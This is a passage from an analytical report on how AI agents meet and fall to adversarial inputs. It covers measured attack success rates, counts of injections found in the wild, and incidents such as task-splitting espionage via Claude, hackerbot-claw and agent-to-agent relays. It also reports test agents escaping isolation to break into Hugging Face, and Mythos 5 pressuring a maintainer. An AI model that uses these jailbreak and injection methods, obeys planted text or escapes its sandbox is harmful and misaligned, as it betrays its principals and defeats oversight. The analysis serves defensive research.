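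When R is below one, each outbreak dies out, but the losses can still be large if new attacks keep arriving. Each initial infection leads on average to 1/(1 − R) infections, counting itself, which is ten when R is 0.9. In the starting case of the daily model, attackers compromised 10,000 agents a day out of a million. With R at 0.9, spread between agents could eventually raise that to nearly 100,000 a day.

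## How well AI attackers break current safeguards

Whether an adversarial input reaches one agent or spreads through a network, the damage it does depends on q, the chance that it succeeds. Published estimates of q for similar safeguards range from zero to nearly 100%, and much of that variation comes from how hard the testers tried.

### Why fixed tests mislead

The easiest way to estimate q is to test a safeguard against a fixed set of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead chose and tuned attacks for each of 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

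Two of the defences change the prompt to emphasise the user's request. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while an attack adjusted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. For Meta SecAlign, a model that its developers trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with an adjusted one. The team also tested four filters that scan text for attacks. Attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time.

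The attacks in a fixed test set all worked on some earlier model. Developers can study them and sometimes train on them, so a low attack success rate may show only that the defence blocks those particular attacks. The set also stays the same when an attack fails, whereas a real attacker tries something else, as Pope observed about filters. Nasr and colleagues warn that when the only evidence for a defence is that it blocks nearly every attack in a public test set, new attacks often break it more easily than they break other defences.

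*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two abilities that the word "adaptive" covers: knowing how a defence works, and refining an attack by watching how the target responds. Refinement alone can be enough to break a defence. When Nasr and colleagues ran an automated search against MELON, a defence built around a hidden check, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence and 95% of the time with full information.

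The team also organised an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the tasks, the participants collectively had a 100% success rate, compared with 69% for automated search. But the 100% pools everyone's efforts, so it is weak evidence about what one person could do alone.

These rates are close to a worst case. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power to find out whether anyone could break each defence, not how much computing that would take. They also note that filters still stop some unsophisticated attacks. A q of 95% would therefore be far too high for most of the adversarial messages an agent receives, but an attacker who is prepared to search for a working attack would succeed far more often than the near-zero rates reported in the original papers.

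### Models that attack on their own

Nasr and colleagues used language models as parts of a search that experts had designed. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) used a much simpler method in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*. They told four reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering) to jailbreak a target, then let each one talk to the target for ten turns without further help. They tested nine targets with 70 harmful requests.

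The headline success rate of 97% means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 attacker-target pairs produced a maximally harmful answer. If each conversation had an independent 10% chance of success, 36 conversations would produce at least one success about 98% of the time. The headline figure is therefore compatible with a fairly low q.

DeepSeek-V3 gave at least one attacker a maximally harmful answer for 90% of the requests, GPT-4o for 61%, and Claude 4 Sonnet for only two of the 70 requests. When the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, each target gave such answers at most about 4% of the time, so most of the maximally harmful answers resulted from the conversations with attackers.

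Success also depended on the attacker. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the requests against at least one target, while Qwen3 235B succeeded on only 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, and sometimes got confused about its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers told them to attack. The experiment shows that an off-the-shelf model can attack another without an expert's help, but not that an agent doing an ordinary job would try.

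### The gap between attacker and target

Attackers and targets are both becoming more capable, and it isn't obvious which side gains more. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) trained 22 open models briefly to stop refusing requests, then used them to attack 29 targets in more than 600 pairings. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and the researchers kept the best result from four attack methods.

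They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Models with higher scores were better attackers and, with a few exceptions, harder targets. For a given target, success depended mainly on the gap between the two scores. Their median curve is

> logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). By this formula, an attacker that scores 60% on the exam should succeed on about 8% of requests against a target that scores 80%. If both score 80%, the attacker should succeed on 31%. If the attacker scores 80% and the target 60%, the figure is 71%.

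The curve implies that general progress doesn't lower q by itself. If every model's score rises by the same amount on the logit scale, the gaps between models stay the same, and so do the predicted success rates. An agent that nobody upgrades becomes much more vulnerable as the others improve. If it scores 80% and the typical score of the agents it deals with rises from 60% to 90%, their predicted success rate against it rises from 8% to 65%. The strongest attacker in the study scored only about 62%, so these examples extrapolate well beyond the data.

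The number of capable attackers can also grow without anyone intending to build them. Success at attacking was most closely related to scores in the social sciences, including psychology, and less closely to scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasion. If so, a company that trains an agent to negotiate or handle complaints may also be making it a better attacker. The agent could still refuse to attack. Models with safety training typically refuse to take part in red-teaming, so Panfilov and colleagues removed their attackers' refusals, but the four reasoning models in Hagendorff and colleagues' experiment needed only an instruction.

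Specialised training can make a model better at resisting or carrying out attacks than its general capability predicts. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their exam scores predicted, though the Llama 2 models among them also tended to refuse harmless requests. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later additions, describes attack models with about a billion parameters that jailbroke much larger models. But Panfilov and colleagues say attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones.

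### Success rates in 2026

Leading models have become much harder to hijack since late 2025. The Opus 4.5 rates below come from a 2025 benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder reported rates as high as 92% on the same benchmark for rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Of the later figures, those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, those for the 15-attempt tests come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and those for coding come from a summary of Anthropic's Fable 5 system card by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026).

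| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, 2025 | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, 2025 | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, 2025 | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer by its screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 2026 | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 2026 | 15 | 2.0% |
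| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

The 2025 and 2026 Gray Swan tests are different, so their rates of 33.6% and 2.0% are not directly comparable. Comparisons within one test are more reliable. The attack success rate after 15 attempts fell by nearly two-thirds between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and the rate for coding attacks fell by four-fifths between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

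A success rate can be easy to misread even when the number of attempts is given. In its browser tests of Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. The attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. These are shares of all attempts, not of the environments the attacker eventually broke. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, 100 attempts per environment would break about 76% of environments. The coding rates in the table would rise similarly over repeated attempts if they count attempts rather than scenarios.

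The setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but the same model was easy to hijack when it operated a computer through the screen. Similarly, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted direct injections well but failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content, which is how text from other agents often arrives.

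The best published result is for Opus 5 as a browser agent, where attacks failed in all 129 test scenarios. That result is still compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%.

Newer models are probably more robust still. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection, and OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust to injections than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, which is a weakness in an agent that deals with strangers.

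For Opus 5, a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts means the average chance per attempt is between 0.13% and 2%. It is near the bottom of that range if each vulnerable target fails only once in 15 attempts, and near the top if it fails every time. The 5% in the daily model's starting case is about right for Opus 4.5 but too high for Opus 5.

### Why variety matters more than volume

Developers often harden an agent by collecting successful attacks and training it to resist them. He et al. found that a larger collection can produce a weaker defence. They ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282.

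The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and tested both copies on 40 new tasks with three unfamiliar attacks. Two of these attacks could make about 250 attempts per task. Against whichever attack worked best, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks and the other copy failed on 11.

He and colleagues suspect that once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it keeps using that trick. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but those features respond to differences in wording, so a reworded trick can pass as a new one.

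In a hypothetical example, an agent is vulnerable to ten tricks, each with an independent 10% chance of working on a given task. Training on 7,000 versions of three tricks leaves seven open, and an attacker who tries all seven has a 52% chance of success. Training on 4,000 attacks that cover six tricks leaves four open, which lowers the attacker's chance to 34%. Adding 70,000 more versions of the original three tricks to the first training set would leave the chance at 52%.

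To test their explanation, He and colleagues sorted the attacks by strategy and measured how well each collection covered attacks it did not contain. Coverage from both tools soon stopped improving much. A third tool, which the researchers rewarded for finding new strategies, achieved much better coverage. Agents trained on its attacks with an improved method almost never fell for fixed attacks, but attackers that could revise their injections over about 250 attempts still succeeded on up to 10% of the test tasks.

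The evidence against large collections is limited. PISmith's collection produced the weaker defence in three of four set-ups, but apart from the 19 against 11, the differences were one or two tasks out of 40. The two tools also differ in ways other than the number of attacks they find. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on the unprotected model, so both trained copies were much safer than that model. The result is a good reason to distrust a developer who boasts of training on thousands of attacks, but it does not justify abandoning such training.

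An ecosystem of agents might try more varied attacks than a single attack tool, because agents from different developers pursue different goals and may stumble on different weaknesses. This is a guess, and if most of the agents run on the same few models, they may all try the same attacks.

### What a passing agent could do

Laboratory attackers have advantages that a passing agent would lack. Nasr and colleagues gave their search the filters' confidence scores, and He and colleagues let attackers see everything the target did after each attempt. A seller's agent that deals with Rowan's agent once gets a single conversation and sees only the replies, so the single-attempt rate is the relevant one. Even Opus 4.5's 4.7% is probably too high for this case, because it comes from an attack that The Decoder describes as "very strong" rather than one improvised during a bike sale.

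But some of the successful attackers had few advantages. Those in Hagendorff and colleagues' experiment had ten turns and saw only the target's replies, conditions similar to those of a long negotiation. They did badly against Claude 4 Sonnet but well against most of the other targets. The objection therefore applies more to agents that run on the most robust models than to those that run on cheap or outdated ones.

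Anyone can also rent access to the commercial model that an agent runs on, practise attacking it for as long as their money and the provider's monitoring allow, and then use what they find against the agent. The self-spreading attack on GPT-5.6 Luna carried over to new users in this way. Practice is less useful when the agent's instructions, tools or filters differ from those in the practice setup, or when its developer has since updated the model.

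Tests of a model can also make an agent look safer than it is, because the agent includes ordinary software that may have flaws. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in about ten days in July 2026. One of them, Manifold Security, found that other browser extensions could make Claude for Chrome read a user's email and documents. The Claude extension's code did not check that commands came from the user, so training the model to resist injections would not have fixed the flaw.

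## How often deployed agents meet adversarial inputs

A low q protects an agent from most of the attacks it meets, but an operator also needs to know how many attacks to expect. One published incident proves only that an attack has happened. To call adversarial inputs routine, an operator needs a rate, either per input or per agent per day.

In the daily model, an agent reads N inputs a day and a share a of them are adversarial, so it meets a × N adversarial inputs a day on average. Adversarial inputs are routine for an operator who should expect at least one across all their agents within their planning period. Suppose each agent reads 200 inputs a day. For Rowan, who has one agent and plans a year ahead, adversarial inputs are routine if a is at least one in 73,000. For a company that runs a million agents and plans a day ahead, the threshold is one in 200 million.

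This definition is based on attempts, not on successes or the damage a success would do. An operator may still have to plan for an attack that is not routine if a single success would be ruinous.

### Injections on web pages

The best measurement of how often agents meet adversarial inputs comes from the web. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample contained 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as "ignore previous instructions", and found 27,860 matches. Two reviewers then removed tutorials, news articles and other pages that only quoted such phrases, which left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

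That is about eight pages per million, or one in 124,000. An agent reading 200 random pages a day would meet one about every 620 days, while a million such agents would together meet about 1,600 a day. Injections on web pages are therefore routine for a large provider, but not quite routine for a single user over a year.

The true rate is probably higher, because a search for known phrases misses disguised wording, new tricks and most injections in languages other than English. A site can also show an injection only to AI agents and serve a clean page to the archive's crawler. However, about 5,400 of the injections were in HTTP headers, technical data that a server sends with a page, and these don't reach an agent that receives only the page's text.

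How often an agent meets injections also depends on which sites it visits. The 10,000 most popular sites had lower injection rates than the rest, but job listings and shopping sites had higher rates, even among fairly popular sites. A shopping agent may therefore meet injections at a higher than average rate.

Few of these texts seem intended to steal anything. Khodayari and colleagues attributed 81% of the Common Crawl injections to the sites' own operators. They also studied a larger collection of 15,387 injections, including some found through two search engines for internet-connected machines. The most common aim in this collection was to make an AI system produce garbage, such as a long string of random numbers. There were 4,093 injections meant to protect personal data or copyrighted text, and 3,096 meant to expose bots, for instance by telling any AI that filled in a form to include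 a particular word. Some had more than one aim. Only 157 were meant to make an agent run commands such as deleting a database, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets.

These results support the claim that people who aren't criminals can create adversarial inputs. A site owner who doesn't want AI companies to copy the site chooses words that will make the companies' agents fail. The owner may have every right to do so, but the text is still an adversarial input for the agent's operator.

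The results are much weaker evidence that anyone is trying hard to find wording that works. In the larger collection, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. The Internet Archive had year-old copies of most of the Common Crawl pages, and 66% of those copies already contained an injection. People testing their wording against each new model would presumably have changed it.

Most of the injections also fail. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise a page, testing 100 injections in four page formats. Small open models followed the injection in 4.2% of runs and closed-source models in 0.6%, far below the rates that determined attackers reach in the laboratory. At eight injected pages per million and a success rate (q) of 0.6%, about one random page in 20 million would divert a closed-source model from its summary. An agent with tools might resist injections better or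 worse than a model that only summarises.

Google ran similar scans on Common Crawl snapshots of two to three billion pages each. It searched for phrases typical of prompt injections, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, then checked the results by hand. It found many pranks, attempts to win recommendations from AI assistants, and instructions telling agents to stay away. Malicious injections were generally crude, but their number rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, the number would triple in a year, but two snapshots are weak evidence for a forecast. Google also published the growth rate without the counts, so its study doesn't show how common malicious injections are.

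Security companies have also published individual examples. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes live attempts to commit financial fraud and steal access keys, and Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, has classified attackers' aims. Calculating a rate from either list would require knowing how many pages the company examined.

### Malicious posts on Moltbook

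On Moltbook, agents read text that other agents (or people posing as agents) wrote for them. For *When Agents Talk* (2026), the security firm 10a Labs collected 228,684 posts that about 39,500 accounts made in the platform's first 17 days. A language model sorted the posts into four groups. People checked a sample of about 400, and a security expert reviewed the posts the model flagged as malicious.

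| Group | Share of posts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 81.7% | Ordinary discussion |
| Toxic | 3.7% | Insults, harassment |
| Manipulative | 12.9% | False authority, invented urgency |
| Malicious | 1.5% | Password theft, scams, harmful commands |

The malicious share of posts, 1.5%, is a better estimate of a than the 18.3% that 10a Labs emphasises, because the larger figure counts all harmful posts, including insults, which are not adversarial inputs. An agent that read 200 random posts a day would meet about three malicious ones, so every regular reader would encounter them routinely.

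This estimate could be too high or too low. Some malicious posts may have been scams aimed at people, which shouldn't count toward a. Some manipulative posts should count, though, because a false claim of authority can make an agent misbehave as surely as a hidden command. Counting all manipulative posts would raise a to about 14%. That is almost certainly too high, since the human reviewers disagreed with the model most often about this category, and 10a Labs warns that it may be too broad.

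A few accounts can also distort the figures. 10a Labs found two spam campaigns that at their peak produced about 5,000 posts in one minute, more than the 3,378 malicious posts in the whole sample. Agents' exposure may also differ from these figures because they read what the platform's ranking shows them, not a random selection of posts.

Two other Moltbook figures measure broader categories of posts, though they are easy to mistake for attack rates. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that 18.4% of 39,026 posts contained language that encourages readers to act, but most of these instructions may be harmless. Filtering is hard on such a platform because blocking every instruction would remove nearly a fifth of the posts. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) classed 28.7% of posts as related to safety, but this group includes discussions of consciousness and AI alignment.

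It is unclear how many of the malicious posts agents wrote on their own initiative, because people can post through agents' accounts and write the files that set each agent's personality and goals. This uncertainty doesn't affect *a*, since a post is equally dangerous to its reader whoever wrote it, but it makes Moltbook better evidence that agents meet adversarial inputs than that they generate them.

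### How much agents read from outsiders

Moltbook also gives a rough idea of how much agents communicate in public. The sample averages about 13,500 posts a day. Later that month the platform had more than 1.5 million registered agents, so fewer than 3% of them appear in the sample as authors. The rest may have only read posts, or done nothing.

Figures from a working company are more useful for estimating N. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper report in *When an AI agent came knocking* that the monitoring company Datadog receives nearly 10,000 pull requests (proposed changes to its code) a week. Datadog built an AI system to check them for malicious code, so N for that system is about 1,400 a day. But only dozens of the weekly requests, probably 1% or less, come from outside the company.

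That small share counts against the premise that agents take many of their inputs from agents with other principals. Datadog's system mostly reads work from inside the company, and some of the outside requests come from people rather than agents. But the absolute number matters more for security, and dozens of chances a week are enough for an outsider to attempt an attack.

Other code projects are exposed in the same way. Hamsen and colleagues counted more than 10,000 public workflows (automated procedures attached to code projects) that use Anthropic's Claude Code action. Microsoft (2026) observed injection attempts in public projects whose workflows used AI from several vendors. Calculating the rate of such attempts would require a count of all the contributions those workflows read.

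Email providers are well placed to measure a because their filters already scan every message. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a filter that treats messages with prompt injections as high-confidence phishing and quarantines them. The filter is on by default for customers with the more expensive protection plan. Microsoft could estimate a for email by dividing the number of messages the filter quarantines by the number it scans, then correcting for the filter's errors.

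Direct messages between different companies' agents are the hardest to measure because each company has only its own logs. Reid and colleagues' conversations with firms suggest this traffic may still be small but don't show how many messages the existing connections carry.

### Who writes the adversarial inputs

Reported incidents can't be used to estimate how often deployed agents meet adversarial inputs, because people report the unusual ones. They do show that, so far, a person has usually been behind such inputs.

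Some criminals now build web pages to trick agents. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports on a fake documentation page for programmers found by the security company Zscaler. The criminals hid text in the page telling coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and how to pay in cryptocurrency. Zscaler tested an agent on the page with 26 different models, and it made the payment with four of them. The criminals had also pushed the page up the search rankings, so an agent working on the relevant programming problem would be much more likely to encounter it than one reading random pages, a difference that can't be seen in a web-wide average.

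In other cases, attackers use agents as tools. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that the hacking group GTG-1002 had used Claude for a cyber-espionage campaign. As Anderson explains, the group got Claude to split the work into harmless-looking tasks and had other Claude agents carry them out. Neither the agents' refusals nor Anthropic's monitoring stopped the tasks, because each task looked innocent on its own. The instructions were adversarial inputs, since the group chose them to get past the safeguards, but they contained nothing like "ignore previous instructions". Every measurement method described above would have missed them.

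*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026, of Pillar Security) describes two kinds of agent that worked on Google's Agent Development Kit. One sorted contributions from the public. The other had more power and was supposed to obey only trusted members of the project. But the sorting agent posted its comments from a trusted account, so anyone who could get it to post the right comment could give orders to the more powerful agent.

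Lisichkin tested this in a replica of the project. The sorting agent at first ignored the planted instructions because its own instructions were to follow the project's guidelines. It complied once Lisichkin presented the request as a step the guidelines called for. Google fixed the weakness but did not pay a reward, because a person would still have had to approve any malicious code. Soon after the discovery, the project added two new automated workflows, and Lisichkin found that one could again trigger the other.

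A person wrote the message and a helpful agent passed it on, much like the go-between in Microsoft Research's test, so neither agent was trying to recruit the other. At least one other outsider had already got the same agent to repeat a planted phrase. This suggests that people do probe agents in well-known public projects, although much of the probing may come from security researchers looking for rewards.

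An account called hackerbot-claw may have been closer to an agent attacking other agents. It described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, reports that the account attacked at least seven public code projects within ten days. It scanned projects for 47 known patterns of weakness. On one project, its first four attempts failed, but it adjusted its approach and succeeded on the fifth and sixth. All six attempts took place within 18 hours.

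The account twice sent malicious instructions to a Datadog agent that sorts incoming reports, and twice planted them in a file that another project's AI reviewer would read. Both agents ran on Claude, which refused all four times. One message to Datadog's agent mentioned a warning from that agent's own system prompt, so this attack was adaptive, though clumsy. The account's successes came from ordinary flaws in scripts that run strangers' code. In the worst case, the attacker stole a credential from Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and used it to delete years of the project's releases.

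The only evidence that hackerbot-claw was autonomous is its own description of itself. Somebody presumably started it, and a person could have chosen its targets. The case shows that an automated attacker can quickly try attacks on many projects and revise the ones that fail, but it doesn't show an agent that began attacking while doing legitimate work.

The clearest examples of agents carrying out attacks without an outside attacker directing them come from tests. Anderson reports that in August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described how Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity test, pressured the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. Nobody had planned an attack on that project. OpenAI's agents also had no outside attacker directing them when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face. But the models in both cases were working on hacking exercises, so these cases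 are weak evidence about agents that negotiate over bicycles or answer customers.

Malicious people are behind the payment traps, the espionage and an unknown share of the malicious posts on Moltbook. Adversarial inputs also come from ordinary, non-malicious activity. On present evidence, the best-measured source of these is the instructions that website owners aim at AI crawlers, most of which are crude and nearly harmless.

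### Two older open networks

If the ecosystem argument is right, automated attacks should become widespread once they are profitable on networks that let strangers' programs interact, as happened on two older networks.

The internet is a familiar example of routine attack. In 2013 the computer scientists Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman introduced ZMap, a program that let one computer probe every public IPv4 address in under 45 minutes. When probing everyone is this fast, an attacker doesn't have to decide who is worth attacking. In 2021 Palo Alto Networks put 320 deliberately weak servers online as decoys. Attackers broke into 80% of them within a day and all of them within a week.

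Ethereum, a public blockchain, is a closer parallel because its traders' programs exploit one another. A transaction on Ethereum normally waits in public view before it takes effect. *Flash Boys 2.0*, a 2019 paper by Daian and colleagues, describes bots that watch the waiting transactions for chances to profit and offer a higher fee so their own transaction goes first. The bots also bid against one another for the same opportunity.

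Some bots can copy a profitable transaction without identifying its purpose. In 2020 two researchers at the investment firm Paradigm tried to rescue about $12,000 in tokens that a user had accidentally left where anyone could claim them. They disguised the rescue, but a bot copied it and took the tokens. Such a bot only has to simulate a transaction and check whether a copy would make a profit.

That check is much harder for someone attacking an AI agent. They often never learn whether an agent obeyed the instruction they planted on a web page. An instruction that works on one model may fail on another, or on the same model the next time, while a weak password works on every attempt. Payments on Ethereum are also final and hard to trace to a person, but a marketplace could refund Rowan and suspend Celine's account.

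Each attempt on an agent also costs more than a network probe. Claude's review of one of hackerbot-claw's malicious contributions cost $0.39. If an AI attacker spent the same on each target, trying once against each of a million agents would cost $390,000. ZMap could reach a million addresses in about a second for almost nothing. Cheaper models will narrow this gap, but a tailored conversation will probably always cost more.

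The web does not yet resemble Ethereum, where bots respond within seconds. Most of the injections in Common Crawl sat on their pages for a year. Public code projects are more like the older networks because strangers can submit material at any time, scripts process it automatically, and public logs often show the attacker what happened. Agents that can spend cryptocurrency would resemble those networks even more. The $3 licence scam is tiny, but it combines an automated victim with a payment that is hard to reverse, the same combination that made attacks on Ethereum worth automating.

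### A range for a

The measured share of inputs that are adversarial ranges from about one in 100,000 for web pages to about one in 70 for posts on Moltbook. The share may be well below this range for an agent that reads only its own company's files, and far above it for one targeted by a skilled attacker.

| What the agent reads | a | One agent, 200 inputs a day | A million such agents |
|---|---|---|---|
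| Random web pages, October 2025 | 0.0008% | One every 620 days | 1,600 a day |
| Starting case of the daily model | 0.1% | One every five days | 200,000 a day |
| Random Moltbook posts, early 2026 | 1.5% | Three a day | 3 million a day |

The two measured rates are not strictly comparable, since Khodayari and colleagues counted injections with any aim and 10a Labs counted malicious posts of any form. But they differ by a factor of about 1,800, more than the different definitions alone could account for. The starting case's 0.1% is an assumption that happens to fall between the two measured rates.

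A single risky source can account for nearly all of an agent's exposure to adversarial inputs. An agent that reads 190 random web pages and ten random Moltbook posts a day would meet an adversarial input about once a week, and about 99% of those inputs would come from Moltbook. Its operator would reduce this exposure far more by blocking Moltbook than by cleaning up the web pages.

Adversarial inputs are already routine for any provider whose agents read the open web on a large scale. For a single user, they are routine if the agent regularly reads a site like Moltbook, and borderline if it only browses the web. This supports the premise that adversarial inputs are part of ordinary operation, but only in the sense that attempts are common, because most of the measured attempts are too crude to get past a good current model.

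The biggest gap is the rate of adversarial inputs in private messages between companies' agents, the traffic the ecosystem argument is mainly about. Marketplaces and payment companies could provide this rate from their logs if they published how many messages they checked, how many they blocked, and their filters' error rates. Ideally they would also record whether a person or an agent chose each message's wording.

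Researchers could also borrow the decoy method from internet security. They could give several hundred agents email addresses, marketplace listings and small budgets, then record how long it takes each agent to receive its first adversarial input and whether later inputs change after earlier ones fail. Making half of the decoys easier to fool would show whether attackers find weak agents and return to them. If the weak agents attracted no more attacks than the strong ones, that would suggest the attacks are indiscriminate rather than aimed at weak targets.

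## Whether a successful attack shows misalignment

A successful attack shows that an agent did something its safeguards should have prevented, but not why. Rowan's agent, for example, could pay $100 for Celine's bike for any of three different reasons.

Celine's agent might say that the bike is two years old when it is ten. Rowan's agent believes this and pays what a two-year-old bike is worth. The attack has deceived Rowan's agent, which is still trying to get Rowan a fair deal and is wrong only about the bike's age.

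Celine's agent might instead send the fake system notice that orders buyers to pay their full budget. If Rowan's agent mistakes this for an instruction from Rowan or the marketplace, the attack has misdirected the agent.

Or Celine's agent might suggest that they skip the haggling, settle on $100 and tell Rowan that nothing cheaper was for sale, saying that the other agents in the market all do this to finish sooner. Rowan's agent knows that this is a lie and that Rowan would object, but it accepts the excuse. In this case the attack has corrupted the agent, which knowingly does something it would otherwise reject.

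Rowan's bank statement would look the same in each case. A tester could tell the cases apart by rerunning the sale and correcting the agent's beliefs. If the agent stops overpaying once it learns the bike's true age, its only problem was a false belief. If it stops once it learns that the seller wrote the notice, it was wrong about who wrote it. If it knows both facts and still cheats Rowan, better information will not fix the problem.

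Calling an agent aligned cannot reasonably mean that it is never deceived, since even a loyal employee can fall for a good forgery. It can mean that the agent takes care in proportion to the stakes, such as by asking for a receipt before paying extra for a newer bike. Deception can still do great harm. The hackers who split an espionage campaign into innocent-looking tasks deceived Claude about the purpose of its work, and better values alone might not have stopped them.

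Misdirection is harder to classify. An agent that mistakes a seller's notice for one from Rowan has a false belief about who wrote it. But an agent that obeys any text phrased as a command, whoever wrote it, is not really acting for its principal, so anyone who claims an agent is aligned has to rule this out.

The claim must also rule out corruption, because values that an AI abandons whenever someone gives it an excuse offer little protection. It is less clear whether the claim must rule out corruption by every possible input.

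### Breaking points and the inputs an agent meets

Pope thinks a successful attack cannot show that a system is misaligned, because even a very good person has a breaking point. He cares more about whether the system steers towards or away from the inputs that would break it. For example, a compulsive gambler who stays out of casinos is still vulnerable, but has good values and acts on them.

This is a strong reply to anyone who demands perfection, but it assumes that the agent can recognise a dangerous input in time and is free to avoid it. Rowan's agent cannot buy a bike without reading what sellers write. And unlike a casino, which a gambler can get away from by going home, a seller's agent can keep rewording its message until one version works.

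The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also rejects the demand for perfection, in an essay on Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that current training methods will give AIs strange, inhuman drives, which will lead to catastrophe once the AIs are powerful enough. Carlsmith accepts that the drives may well be strange, and that a very powerful AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals would create a nearly worthless future.

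Carlsmith answers that developers should build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to go "rogue" (to resist shutdown or seize power, for example). A refusal to take certain actions can leave more room for error than a goal for the whole future, because the AI only has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it "is in fact exposed to", meaning those that give it an opportunity to go rogue.

He compares such an AI to an image classifier. Small alterations that would not fool a person can make a classifier mislabel an image, yet classifiers can be reliable enough for practical use, even on unfamiliar pictures. The comparison works well for a program that sorts holiday photos, which nobody is trying to fool, but less well for one that blocks banned images, because people who want to post them will alter them until one gets through.

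The ecosystem argument complicates the phrase "in fact exposed to", because if other agents help choose what an AI reads, the inputs it receives depend partly on its own weaknesses. Suppose a model misbehaves on one dangerous input in a billion, and its copies together receive a million dangerous inputs a year. If those inputs arrive at random, the chance of any failure that year is about one in 1,000. If another agent finds an input that works and posts it where the copies will read it, a failure is almost certain.

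Carlsmith's standard still applies despite this objection, because it covers any inputs a model receives, including those that opponents choose. But a developer can no longer check whether a model meets the standard by testing it on inputs like those that earlier models received. Carlsmith says that strange motivations make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in new situations, and that relying on smarter-than-human AIs with such motivations to refuse power seems "extremely dangerous".

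Anthropic states a similar requirement in its constitution for Claude, a public 2026 document that describes the character and conduct the company wants the model to have. The constitution lists adversarial pressure among the differences between Claude's position and a human professional's. It says that many people work hard and repeatedly to make Claude misbehave, using false contexts, impersonation and clever arguments, and that Claude's good conduct therefore needs to be especially robust.

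Those three methods correspond closely to deception, misdirection and corruption, and the constitution treats them differently. It says Claude can act reasonably on information that later proves false, and that whoever supplied the information bears some of the responsibility. It says Claude should treat instructions inside emails and documents as information rather than commands. Its strictest guidance covers a few absolute limits, which Claude should refuse to cross even if it cannot rebut an argument for doing so. The constitution describes what Anthropic wants, so it isn't evidence that Claude behaves this way.

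### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. The agents were supposed to work in isolation without internet access, but they installed software from the same internal server. One agent with an impossible task found that it could create folders on the server and that other agents could read the folders' names, so it asked for help in a folder name.

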